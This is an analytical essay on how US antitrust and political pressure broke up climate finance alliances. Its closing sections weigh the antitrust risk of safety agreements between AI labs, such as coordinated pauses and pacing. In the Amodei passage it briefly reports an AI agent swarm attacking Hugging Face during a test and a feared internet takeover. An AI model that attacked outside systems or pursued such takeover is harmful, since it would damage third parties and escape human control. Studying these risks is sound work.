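Munich Re left the insurers' alliance but stayed in the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, a group of pension funds, insurers and other institutions that invest their own or their members' money. It told Reuters that the antitrust risk in the asset owners' group was "significantly lower" because its members held a smaller share of the world's assets. It had objected to the insurers' alliance because the members held a large share of the insurance market. A competition lawyer would reason the same way, and Munich Re left six weeks before the attorneys general wrote their letter, so it apparently feared the law itself and did not need a specific threat.

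Allianz made the same choice in May without giving a reason. Its case is more ambiguous, because the states' power over insurers would also explain why it left one group and stayed in the other. The asset owners' group survived the same letter, so an accusation of collusion was evidently not enough to break up an alliance.

The asset managers show a different pattern. When State Street and JPMorgan's asset management arm quit Climate Action 100+ in February 2024, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative still listed both as signatories, as Rives noted. Two months earlier, the House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed State Street and BlackRock for documents about both Climate Action 100+ and other climate initiatives, so the subpoenas alone cannot explain why State Street left only one group. The obvious difference between the two groups is that Climate Action 100+ had just introduced phase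 two, which asked investors to do more.

### Stricter demands made the legal risk worse

An earlier dispute shows how the alliances' demands and the legal threats reinforced each other. In June 2022, Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the alliances, announced stricter criteria. Financial firms would have a year to publish a transition plan, align all their lobbying with net zero, and restrict their support for fossil fuel projects that did not capture their emissions.

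By September several American banks had warned that they might have to leave. Rives and Barrett say the banks were worried about antitrust law. *Why a Net-Zero Pledge Nets Zero Progress*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports instead that they feared breaking Republican states' anti-ESG laws. Both worries make sense, since a joint rule against financing coal could count as a boycott under either kind of law.

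Race to Zero quickly softened the text, admitting that there "may be cause for legal concern", and the banks stayed. This is the closest available thing to an experiment, because the banks, laws and politicians were the same before and after, and the banks stopped threatening to leave once the demand was dropped. Counting departures also understates the effect of legal pressure, because the alliance had weakened its rules two years before any large American bank left.

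BlackRock objected to phase two of Climate Action 100+ on similar grounds, saying that a promise to pursue emission cuts across all its clients' assets would "raise legal considerations, particularly in the US". But some of the investors that joined after the announcement were American, so phase two seems to have put off mainly the largest managers, which had the most to lose.

Strict demands explain less of the decline of the banks' alliance after 2024. Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) quotes Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, who thought that banks around the world were "getting cold feet" because they would soon have to produce detailed transition plans. This could well be true of some banks. However, although softer rules had kept the American banks in the alliance in 2022, the European banks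 HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in 2025 even after it had dropped its strict 1.5°C requirement.

### Why the banks waited for the election

The Texas attorney general began investigating banks' membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2022, according to the London School of Economics. But the six largest American banks left only after the 2024 election, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). An antitrust investigation was not enough to make them leave while Joe Biden was president.

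In *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO considered the change in American climate policy the main reason for the departures. It expected the new administration to support oil and gas and cut back on clean energy, which would make fossil fuel projects more attractive to lenders and green ones less so. But a bank can finance more oil projects without leaving an alliance, as many members had done. Major banks' lending to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024, according to Levy and Kaplan, and the alliance was at its largest that year. Changed profits alone are therefore unlikely to have made six banks leave within a few weeks.

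The election also made the antitrust threat more serious, so the two explanations overlap. Trump would appoint the heads of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and a bank could guess that they would be friendlier to the states' theories. Both agencies did later support the states in the coal case. Texas and its allies filed that case in the month of the election, which showed that they were willing to sue a financial firm over its climate commitments.

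We therefore cannot tell from the timing whether the banks feared antitrust cases, boycott laws or a hostile president, only that the cause was mainly American. The alliance still had about 120 of its roughly 140 members when it closed, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025). But the members that left were among the largest. ABN AMRO calculated that the first American and Canadian exits alone removed 22 per cent of the alliance's assets. The three American members that remained at the end were Amalgamated Bank, Climate First Bank and Areti Bank, none of them a Wall Street bank.

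### The exits outside the United States

Most of the foreign banks known to have left had good reason to worry about the United States because they had large American businesses, which makes their exits less surprising. Toronto-Dominion and Bank of Montreal own large American retail banks, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS do substantial business in the country. Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5°C climate target* reports that banks from Japan and Australia had also left before the alliance's members voted to loosen its rules. Japan's largest banks lend heavily in the United States, and one of them, MUFG, is the biggest shareholder in Morgan Stanley.

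Other departures had nothing to do with American threats. GLS, a German bank and founding member, left in 2023 because the alliance was too weak. A report by European campaign groups had found that the alliance's largest banks had put $270 billion into fossil fuel expansion since joining. GLS's spokesperson, Antje Tonnis, asked in The Japan Times (2024), "What sense does it make to be in an alliance like that?" The Dutch bank Triodos also left. Its chief economist, Hans Stegeman (2025), argued that banks abandon voluntary promises as soon as those promises threaten to constrain them, and called for regulation instead. Macquarie of Australia considered membership no longer necessary, according to InvestorDaily.

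Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022, before the attorneys general questioned the large managers about antitrust. But it was already under other political pressure. Shortly before it left, Republican attorneys general had cited its climate commitments in asking the federal energy regulator not to renew its permission to hold large stakes in utilities. Attributing every exit under political pressure to antitrust law would therefore be misleading.

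Some firms probably left because others had. Hartanto and colleagues studied the share prices of 102 listed banks around the dates when members left the banks' alliance, between December 2024 and August 2025. On several of those dates, the shares of banks that *stayed* did worse than the market's movements would predict. The researchers conclude that investors saw continued membership as more costly once the alliance was losing credibility. This would help explain why exits continued after the alliance relaxed its rules.

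### Did membership change what banks did?

Even a minor threat can make a firm leave an alliance if it gets little out of membership. For banks, there is good evidence on this point. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's records of loans to companies in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. They were mostly very large, averaging €446 billion in assets, compared with about €30 billion for the others.

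The researchers compared lending in three ways at once: before and after a bank joined, in the sectors it had promised to clean up and in other sectors, and by members and non-members. A simple check of whether members lent less to polluters after joining would not have been enough, because polluters might have wanted fewer loans for other reasons. Suppose that members' lending grew by 3 per cent in the targeted sectors and 5 per cent elsewhere, a gap of two points. If non-members' lending grew by 4 per cent and 6 per cent, the gap was the same, so joining made no difference.

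That is roughly what they found for 2018 to 2023. Their preferred test compared members' and non-members' lending to the *same* company, and the estimated effect of joining was close to zero. They could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that joining had cut lending to targeted sectors by more than 2.7 per cent. Members were even three percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted sector. In a separate test of the banks' worldwide lending to mining, including oil, gas and coal, they ruled out a cut of more than 4 per cent.

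Interest rates barely moved either. In the targeted sectors, the results ruled out an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points. The estimate for mining companies was a less precise 0.24-point increase, and the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to 0.55.

Sastry and colleagues also tested whether members had helped polluters change. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely than others to set a climate target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, the best-known body that checks such targets. Their emissions also did not fall significantly more than those of other companies, in a sample of 844 that must report emissions under the EU's carbon market. However, members' own overall ESG ratings from the data company MSCI rose by more than half a notch after they joined, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA.

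The study covers only banks based in the euro area, so it doesn't include the American banks whose departure did the most damage. It follows members for only about two years after they joined. By then, ten of the 34 had not yet set a sector target, and the first targets were for 2030. Some earlier studies that it reviews found that lenders cut credit to coal miners or to companies with high reported emissions. The study's results are strong evidence that membership had changed little by 2023, but they cannot show that the commitments would never have had an effect.

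Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' share prices fell by an average of 2 per cent when they joined. They take this as a sign that investors considered the alliance's promises credible and costly. Because the founders all joined at the launch, other news at the time could account for part of the fall. Share prices did not change significantly when other banks joined later or when banks left.

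Hartanto and colleagues also found that leaving had no significant effect on banks' share prices on average, although American leavers tended to do better than the rest. If investors had thought membership exposed a bank to ruinous damages, its share price should have risen noticeably when it left. But investors may have expected the exits, and leaving does not cancel past liability.

There is no comparable evidence for the insurers, most of which left before their first targets were due.

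### What banks did after leaving

Few of the banks that left the alliance dropped their promises at first, which suggests the alliance had not been holding them to those promises. By the autumn of 2025, every bank that had left except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping some kind of net-zero pledge, according to Trellis. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned both its 2050 goal and its 2030 goals.

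In *State of the Banking Transition 2025*, Brochard, Diaz Puerto and colleagues (2025) looked at policies in more detail. They work at the TPI Centre, a London School of Economics research group that assesses companies' climate plans. They used public documents to answer the same 67 yes-or-no questions about 26 large banks in 2024 and 2025, and 95 per cent of the answers did not change. The average score fell by less than one point, to only 18 per cent.

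The changes that banks did make often weakened their policies. Several replaced firm commitments with vaguer ones or added exceptions to their fossil fuel policies. But average scores fell most in Europe and North America, and most large European banks were still in the alliance at the time. The weakening was therefore not confined to banks that had left, and staying in the alliance did not prevent it.

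The assessment used documents published before 18 July 2025, only about half a year after the American exits, and promises may take longer than that to weaken. *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (Lim, 2025) reports that Singapore's three largest banks all said after the alliance closed that they would keep their targets. In the same article, Maria Teresa Punzi, a researcher in Singapore, warned that without peer pressure banks could be left with "zombie targets" that nobody turns into progress.

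This affects what we can learn from the collapse about other agreements. Suppose a bank values its membership at $20 million a year and spends $15 million a year meeting the requirements. A legal threat that costs it another $6 million a year is enough to make it leave. If it valued membership at $100 million a year, it would stay despite the same threat. The threat causes the exit in the first case, but only because the bank was gaining just $5 million a year from membership. The climate finance alliances seem to have been close to the first case, at least for banks. A pact that its members valued highly could survive the threats that broke up these alliances.

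### A judgement on each alliance

The evidence is strongest for the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance. Without the threats from state officials, it would very probably have survived 2023. Munich Re openly cited antitrust as a reason for leaving, and the largest wave of exits followed within days of the attorneys general's letter. That letter's force came partly from the states' power over insurers, so a purely antitrust threat might have driven out fewer members.

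Antitrust pressure was probably also the main reason the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025. The initiative did so after BlackRock left. BlackRock was by then a defendant in the coal case, and it told clients that its membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. This judgement is less certain because Trump had been elected two months earlier, and the initiative had survived without difficulty when Vanguard left in 2022.

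American political pressure was very probably decisive in the collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, but antitrust was only one part of that pressure. Investigations had not driven out the large American banks before the election. Afterwards, the threat of antitrust cases grew along with every other kind of pressure, so nobody can say with confidence how many banks would have left without that threat.

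Antitrust threats did the least damage to Climate Action 100+. They probably made phase two look riskier to the largest American managers, but the new demands determined when those managers left. Most other members stayed, despite facing much the same accusations.

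## Does the strictest competition regime set the limit for everyone?

Large insurers and banks left their climate alliances even though the UK's competition authority was willing to consider agreements that 23 American attorneys general treated as possible boycotts. A possible explanation is the strictest-regime limit, the claim that firms active in many countries can agree only on what the most restrictive competition regime allows. Legal scholars developed the idea mainly from mergers, which it explains well. It explains the climate finance alliances less well, because no American court had banned them. Some members left because of threats, but many others stayed despite the same threats.

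### How one country's rules can bind everyone

Several competition regimes can apply to one agreement. *Antitrust Law in Global Markets* (Bradford, 2012) reports that over 100 countries have competition laws. Many of these laws, including the American and European ones, reach foreign conduct that affects the home market. In 1909 the US Supreme Court confined American antitrust law to acts inside the country, but American courts had moved away from that rule by 1945. China and India have since claimed a similar reach.

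Conduct that one country allows can still be illegal in another. The leading American case, *Hartford Fire* (1993), also involved insurers. California and other states accused reinsurers in London of conspiring to restrict the cover that American businesses could buy, and the reinsurers answered that British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. As Bradford explains the ruling, American courts need not give way to foreign law unless there is a "true conflict", meaning that one country *requires* what another forbids. If Britain allows a firm to join an agreement but does not require it to, the firm can obey both countries' laws by staying out. The British guidance on climate agreements does not require anyone to make one, so it would not help a defendant in Texas.

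A large firm also cannot easily give up the strict market. In 2001 General Electric tried to buy Honeywell, another American company, for just under $45 billion. The US Justice Department cleared the deal with conditions, but the European Commission prohibited it. The two companies could have avoided European law only by withdrawing from the EU, so they had to drop the deal worldwide. Bradford calls this pattern "strictest regime wins". Although a firm can leave a small country whose rules it dislikes, no global bank would give up the United States to stay in a climate alliance.

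*The Case for International Antitrust* (Guzman, 2004) shows that the combined limit can be tighter than any single country's law. One country might be strict about agreements between competitors and relaxed about agreements between manufacturers and shops, while another does the opposite. A firm active in both must follow the strict half of each policy, a combination neither country wanted.

Guzman adds that two reviews are riskier than one even under identical rules, because officials judge cases differently. This matters inside the United States too, where fifty attorneys general can enforce the same federal law. If each had, hypothetically, a 2 per cent chance of objecting to an agreement and decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 64 per cent. Attorneys general from the same party tend to act together, so the chance would be lower in practice, but a firm still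 has to worry about the one most likely to object.

There is recent evidence that a few strict authorities decide the outcomes of mergers. Hartley (2026), in *The International Antitrust Paradox*, analysed large cross-border mergers and found that a small set of jurisdictions had disproportionate influence over them. Sokol (2017) makes a similar argument about firms' everyday conduct, and warns that overly rigid rules in one place can hurt consumers everywhere.

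### Objections to the argument

This theory fits mergers easily because two companies cannot combine in one country and stay separate in another, and they often need official clearance first. A climate alliance needed no clearance, and its members could in theory have made different promises in different countries.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules spread to the rest of the world:

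- It has a large consumer market.
- Its regulators are capable.
- It has the political will to impose strict rules.
- The people or firms it regulates cannot simply move elsewhere.
- Firms find it impractical to behave differently in different markets.

"The Brussels Effect", by Anu Bradford, sets out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules can spread worldwide. It concluded that only the EU met all five, partly because the United States had shown little interest in strict regulation. On climate alliances, however, the United States was the stricter of the two, and Republican officials supplied the political will. Finance is usually hard for one country to control because capital can move, but a bank can't move its American branches and customers elsewhere. It is less clear whether banks could have kept the alliances' promises in some markets while dropping them in others.

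A firm can follow a strict rule in one country and a looser one in another if it can separate its conduct by country. The European Commission made Microsoft offer European customers a version of Windows without its media player, while the American settlement required nothing comparable, so Microsoft could obey the strict rule in Europe and sell its usual product elsewhere. Guzman makes a similar point about prices. A firm with market power can behave well in countries with effective enforcement and overcharge customers in the rest, as long as it is costly to resell the goods across borders. A bank could likewise have promised to lend less to coal companies in Europe without promising anything about its lending in Wyoming. But the banks' alliance asked members to bring their whole portfolios into line with net zero, so a bank could not join without making a promise about its American lending.

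Another objection is that competition authorities rarely contradict one another. When Bradford was writing in 2012, the General Electric–Honeywell merger was the only one on which the American and European authorities had reached conflicting decisions. *The governance of overlapping jurisdictions* attributes the small number of conflicts to the authorities' cooperation to prevent them. This is weak evidence against the limit, because a firm that expects a ban in one country may change its plans before any authority decides, leaving no conflict on record. The cooperation is also between the European Commission and US federal agencies, so it does not restrain the attorney general of Texas or a coal company seeking damages.

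Some scholars think overlapping laws do more good than harm. Bradford notes that poorer countries often rely on American or European authorities to punish international cartels they cannot pursue themselves. *Extraterritoriality and Conflict of Laws Theory* argues that moderate conflict gives countries a reason to negotiate. *Rethinking Decentralized Antitrust Regimes* urges the United States to negotiate because other countries could one day set strict rules that American firms would have to follow everywhere. These may be good reasons to tolerate the strictest regime's limit or to bargain over it, but they do not show that firms can escape it in the meantime.

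### The strictest law and the most credible threat

On paper, US law was not obviously the strictest regime for the alliances. It was stricter than EU law in excluding climate benefits, but under the US rule of reason the plaintiff must prove harm, whereas firms that rely on the EU exemption must justify their agreement.

The United States differed more in how plaintiffs enforced the law. According to Bradford, private plaintiffs brought 95 per cent of federal antitrust cases, whereas private suits were then very rare in Europe. A 2014 EU directive has since made them easier. Bradford suggests that treble damages and prison sentences could make up for narrower American rules, so the two systems might deter firms about equally.

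A firm deciding whether to stay in an alliance weighs the expected cost, which depends on enforcement as well as the law. A small chance of paying treble damages in one country can have a higher expected cost than a certain but modest fine in another. A country with a more lenient law can therefore set the tighter limit if its penalties are high enough and someone there is keen to sue.

The history of the alliances supports the view that the threat of enforcement set the limit, rather than the law itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act was the same when the American banks left as when they joined, but the officials who might enforce it had changed. Amalgamated Bank, which is fully subject to US law, stayed in the banks' alliance until the end. If the law itself had set the limit, Amalgamated should have been among the first to leave. A threat has more effect on firms with greater US exposure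 or more hostile regulators.

Threats may also come from places with little to gain from the agreement. Guzman assumes that governments favour local interests over foreign ones. If that holds for states, an attorney general in a coal-mining state will count local mines' losses in full and give little weight to the benefits of lower emissions for people elsewhere. Opponents can choose where to complain. Bradford observes that American companies have taken complaints about competitors to the European Commission because of its reputation for aggressive investigation. A coal producer with a grievance against an alliance would likewise go to Texas, even if authorities in London were friendly to the alliance.

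### An invented example: five firms in an alliance

A threat to one firm can break up an alliance whose other members had little to fear. In this invented example, an alliance has five firms, and each gains 10 for every other member, so each starts with a gain of 40. The gain might come from shared costs, prestige, or knowing that competitors have made the same promise.

Members also face expected US legal costs, which vary with their US exposure. These are 60 for firm A, 35 for B, 25 for C, 15 for D and 5 for E. A firm leaves if its cost is higher than its gain.

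| Members | Gain for each | Highest cost among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 40 | 60 (A) | A leaves |
| B, C, D, E | 30 | 35 (B) | B leaves |
| C, D, E | 20 | 25 (C) | C leaves |
| D, E | 10 | 15 (D) | D leaves |
| E | 0 | 5 (E) | E leaves |

At the start, only A had a reason to leave, and the other four would have stayed in an alliance of five. E has almost no American business, but it leaves too because it has no one left to cooperate with.

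If the costs are instead 60, 25, 15, 5 and 5, A still leaves and the gain for the others falls to 30. But B stays because its cost is only 25, and C, D and E stay too. If we reduce A's cost in the original list from 60 to 39, nobody leaves, because A's gain of 40 is just above its cost.

The outcome depends on whether an exit reduces the gain below the next firm's cost, not on the total legal cost, which is 119 in the alliance that keeps everyone and 110 in the one that loses A. In the original alliance, a slightly lower cost for B, 29 instead of 35, would have kept B in after A left, and C, D and E would have stayed too.

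A more valuable alliance is also harder to break. If each firm gained 16 for every other member, it would start with a gain of 64, and even A would stay. British permission would not change the costs in the example, which all arise in the United States. It could help only by making membership more valuable, for instance if British clients preferred to deal with members.

In the example, firms look only at the current membership, but real firms also try to guess what the others will do. Even if no firm has a reason to leave first, all of them would leave if each expected the others to, because a lone member gains nothing. A well-publicised exit can therefore weaken an alliance by more than the loss of one member, which may be why the first departures from the insurers' alliance unnerved those who remained. The example also holds legal costs constant, although each exit could raise or lower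 them for the remaining members.

The insurers' alliance behaved much like the original five firms. It had only 30 members, and each exit made the next more likely. Climate Action 100+ was more like the alliance that lost only A. Its largest American managers left, but it had over 700 investors, so most exits made little difference to the rest. Its organisers had expected some losses. Kirsten Spalding of Ceres, the investor network that oversees its North American work, told Jessop and Kerber that pressing certain companies for results "was going to be uncomfortable for some investors".

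### Membership through a foreign subsidiary

Firms and alliances tried several ways to avoid US antitrust pressure. One was partial membership, which BlackRock used in Climate Action 100+ and three other American groups used in the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. Each initiative stayed connected to the firms and their European clients. But Climate Action 100+ no longer covered most of BlackRock's assets, and so lost much of the firm's voting power at American companies.

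Whether a subsidiary can hold an alliance together depends on how much its membership is worth to the other members. Suppose firm A in the original example withdraws but keeps its European subsidiary in the alliance. The subsidiary has no US legal costs, and its membership is worth 6 to each of the other firms instead of 10. B then gains 36, which is more than its cost of 35, and the other firms all stay. If the subsidiary's membership is worth only 4, B gains 34 and leaves, and C, D and E follow.

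The legal protection is also incomplete. A London subsidiary that joined others in pressing a Wyoming mine to cut output could still come under American law, because the cut could harm American coal buyers. A subsidiary is safer if it deals only with European companies, but then the alliance loses its help with American ones.

### Rules that vary by country

Guzman's point about separate markets suggests that members could instead make strict promises in Europe and weaker ones in the United States. None of the four groups seems to have fully tried this. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative came closest when it rewrote its commitment, but it dropped the 2050 portfolio date for everyone instead of adding a weaker version for American managers. French and British managers lost a common promise because it had become too risky for American ones. The initiative kept most of its signatories, but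 BlackRock and Vanguard did not rejoin under the weaker text.

An alliance with separate regional rules could have kept the 2050 date in Europe. It would also have had some legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Empagran* (2004) that foreign plaintiffs cannot sue under the Sherman Act if their injury is independent of any harm in the United States. But the alliance would have promised much less. If a bank had equal coal lending on each side of the Atlantic and halved only the European part, its total would fall by a quarter. Its European clients might then borrow from American banks that had made no promise. Since coal and oil trade across borders, a large enough European agreement might also affect American prices and so fall under American law.

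### Guidance without members

The banks' alliance went furthest, keeping only its public guidance. This gives better legal protection than a subsidiary or a weaker common text, because a bank can use the guidance without agreeing to anything with its competitors.

In exchange, the banks lost any assurance that their competitors had made the same promise and would keep it. This may have been a small loss, because evidence from the euro area suggests that joining had not changed their lending much. It would be a large loss for firms willing to act only if their competitors did too.

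The insurers' new forum is a compromise. It has members but, as Boyce reports, sets no targets. Insurers can still develop methods together there, but they no longer share a deadline that an attorney general could attack.

### When the limit binds

US exposure alone does not stop a firm from cooperating abroad. In 2022 Coca-Cola, which has a large American business, joined other soft-drink suppliers in a Dutch plan to remove plastic handles from multipacks. That year the Dutch authority also approved a plan by an association of hundreds of garden centres to stop selling plants from growers that used illegal pesticides, according to Boyce. This was a collective refusal to deal, the kind of conduct that American attorneys general suspected among insurers. But neither Dutch plan obviously affected American customers, so an American plaintiff had little to complain about.

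The limit binds when four conditions are met:

- The agreement affects the strict country's market, and members cannot leave that market out of it.
- They have too much business there to give it up.
- Someone there is able and willing to sue or punish them.
- The expected cost is higher than the value of membership for some members, and their exits make others leave.

The insurers' alliance met all of these in the spring of 2023. The threat to the banks' alliance became strong enough to drive out its large American members only after the 2024 election. Climate Action 100+ survived because its exits did not set off a general collapse. A foreign government could loosen the limit by *requiring* the conduct, since an American court might then find a true conflict between the two countries' laws and defer. Neither the EU nor the UK required the alliances' conduct.

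Firms with substantial American business mostly led the exits, which is consistent with the claim. The best counterexample is the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, which survived an accusation of collusion from the same attorneys general, although Munich Re thought the antitrust risk there was much lower. The coal case could provide a better test. If BlackRock and State Street win, the antitrust risk of joining an alliance should fall, though state boycott laws would remain. If large American firms still stay away for years afterwards, the better explanation would be that they don't want to join, rather than that they fear antitrust law.

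## How would an agreement between AI labs differ in antitrust law?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, compete directly with one another. If they agreed to slow down, they would be limiting their own products, which is closer to an ordinary cartel than anything the climate finance alliances signed. But an AI safety pact, meaning any agreement on safety between competing developers, doesn't have to slow anyone down. Under US antitrust law, sharing safety information is the least risky, followed by joint testing and then common standards. A coordinated pause, in which labs stop developing or releasing certain models for a time, and a pacing agreement, which slows the development of more capable models without stopping it, are both much riskier.

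### Sharing information, testing and standards

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the forum supports independent safety research and announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, found very few public details about how the sharing works.

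Courts normally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, and the legal risk depends on what the firms share. A lab can safely warn its rivals that a particular trick gets models to explain how to build a weapon. If it adds that its next model, due in March, will resist the trick, it reveals a release date, and a rival may feel free to delay its own launch.

A newer proposal carries more antitrust risk. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity fell during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI asked other labs to publish their figures too and suggested using them to measure pacing, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #196*. Publishing to everyone is legally safer than telling only competitors, because customers can also use the information. But in the Texas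 coal case, the judge accepted that disclosures about future output could restrain trade, and a lab's training progress is a clue to its future products.

Joint testing has a precedent from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Each remained free to decide what to do about the results, and neither learned much about the other's plans because the models were already public. Felstead considers it a shortcoming that the tests came after release, since earlier tests could catch problems sooner. But testing before release would also show each lab its competitor's next product. An outside tester could reduce that risk by keeping the details from the competing lab. If each lab promised not to release a model until its rival had approved it, the tests would become a way to restrict output.

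The antitrust treatment of common standards depends largely on whether the labs agree only on how to measure a danger or also on what to do about it. A shared test for whether a model can break into computer networks resembles the banks' common method for counting emissions. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes a stricter version with "capability checkpoints". This version combines a standard with a conditional pause, because a model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could continue.

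Standards can also exclude competitors. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, claiming that plastic was dangerous. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they had no immunity from antitrust law. Some critics suspect AI labs of a similar motive. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a lab that accepts a costly constraint gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on everyone else. If certifying each model cost $50 million, for instance, a large lab could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close.

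### A pause after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed design for a pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Labs or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
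3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett offer four legal forms for this scheme. The first, voluntary pausing, relies only on public pressure. A lab that decides on its own to stop has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. OpenAI made a similar promise on its own in its charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI also promised to *assist* that project, under terms to be settled case by case, and those terms would be an agreement between competitors.

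Under a pausing agreement, the labs contract with one another to hire an outside tester, report failures and stop work until their models meet the thresholds. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as per se illegal, because the labs agree to restrict what they research, develop and supply.

The mutual auditor version avoids a contract between the labs. Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports a failure in that lab's model or a competitor's. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion.

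Separate contracts offer only limited protection, however. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each agreed on the understanding that its rivals would too. A federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. An AI lab would likewise sign with the auditor only because its competitors were signing.

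In Alaga and Schuett's last option, the law requires the pause. Labs that stop to comply with a statute have not conspired, so this option raises no antitrust problem.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on labs in September to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun developers' ability to control it. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

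1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
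3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not think labs could carry out the second step on their own. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes, he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he wanted the waiver so that labs could even *discuss* joint limits. In another passage, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reproduces, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

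The first step, admitting evaluators, carries little antitrust risk if each lab takes it alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised that his company would also do so. Two matching public promises do not by themselves make an agreement, and Judge Kernodle took a similar view of climate pledges in the coal case. But evaluators who worked inside several labs would know each lab's progress and would have to keep that information from the other labs.

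For the second step, Holland & Knight lists three things that labs might agree to limit: the computing power they use for training, the way they structure their training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI. A limit on computing power would add chip suppliers and data-centre operators to the possible plaintiffs. Labs would buy fewer chips and rent less data-centre space, and antitrust law also protects suppliers from buyers' cartels.

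Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public use. An agreement between labs to do this would be even harder to defend than an agreement to slow research, because it would deny customers products that already existed.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure companies that they would not fall behind competitors by being careful, but a plaintiff would quote the phrase to show that the labs wanted relief from competition.

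Amodei had shifted his emphasis by the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he restated the second step as democratic governments and industry working *together* to govern the pace of AI, and outlined possible legislation. He also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The change makes legal sense because antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to government rules than to limits that companies negotiate among themselves.

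### Why a credible pause proves an agreement

A coordinated pause takes the form of an output restriction, which US courts usually treat as per se illegal. Kernodle did not apply that rule to the asset managers because they invested in the coal companies and did not produce coal themselves. The AI labs would be in the same position as the coal producers.

A pause would leave existing models on sale and affect only future ones, which might help the labs. But antitrust law also covers competition to improve a product. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay devices that reduced exhaust fumes. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory. An AI pause differs in an important way, because the car makers had allegedly delayed a technology that made their product safer. The alleged agreement took the same form as a pause would, though,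 and courts applying the per se rule judge an agreement by its form.

The labs' better argument is that judges apply the rule only to kinds of agreement they know well, and no court has ruled on a pause in response to a failed safety test. Felstead notes that courts may also decline to use the rule where an industry needs some restraints for its product to exist. The Supreme Court gave college football as an example in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams cannot play one another without common rules. AI labs can make and sell models without agreeing on anything, so they could not use this second argument.

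Even novelty would not help them deny that an agreement existed. A pause is worth little unless the labs trust one another to stop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features which create this trust also prove the existence and terms of an agreement:

- A binding commitment is itself the agreement that Section 1 requires.
- A duty to notify the others gives each lab information about its competitors' unreleased models.
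- Verification shows that the labs were relying on one another, and did not each decide alone.
- Penalties suggest that some members would otherwise have found it profitable to keep going.

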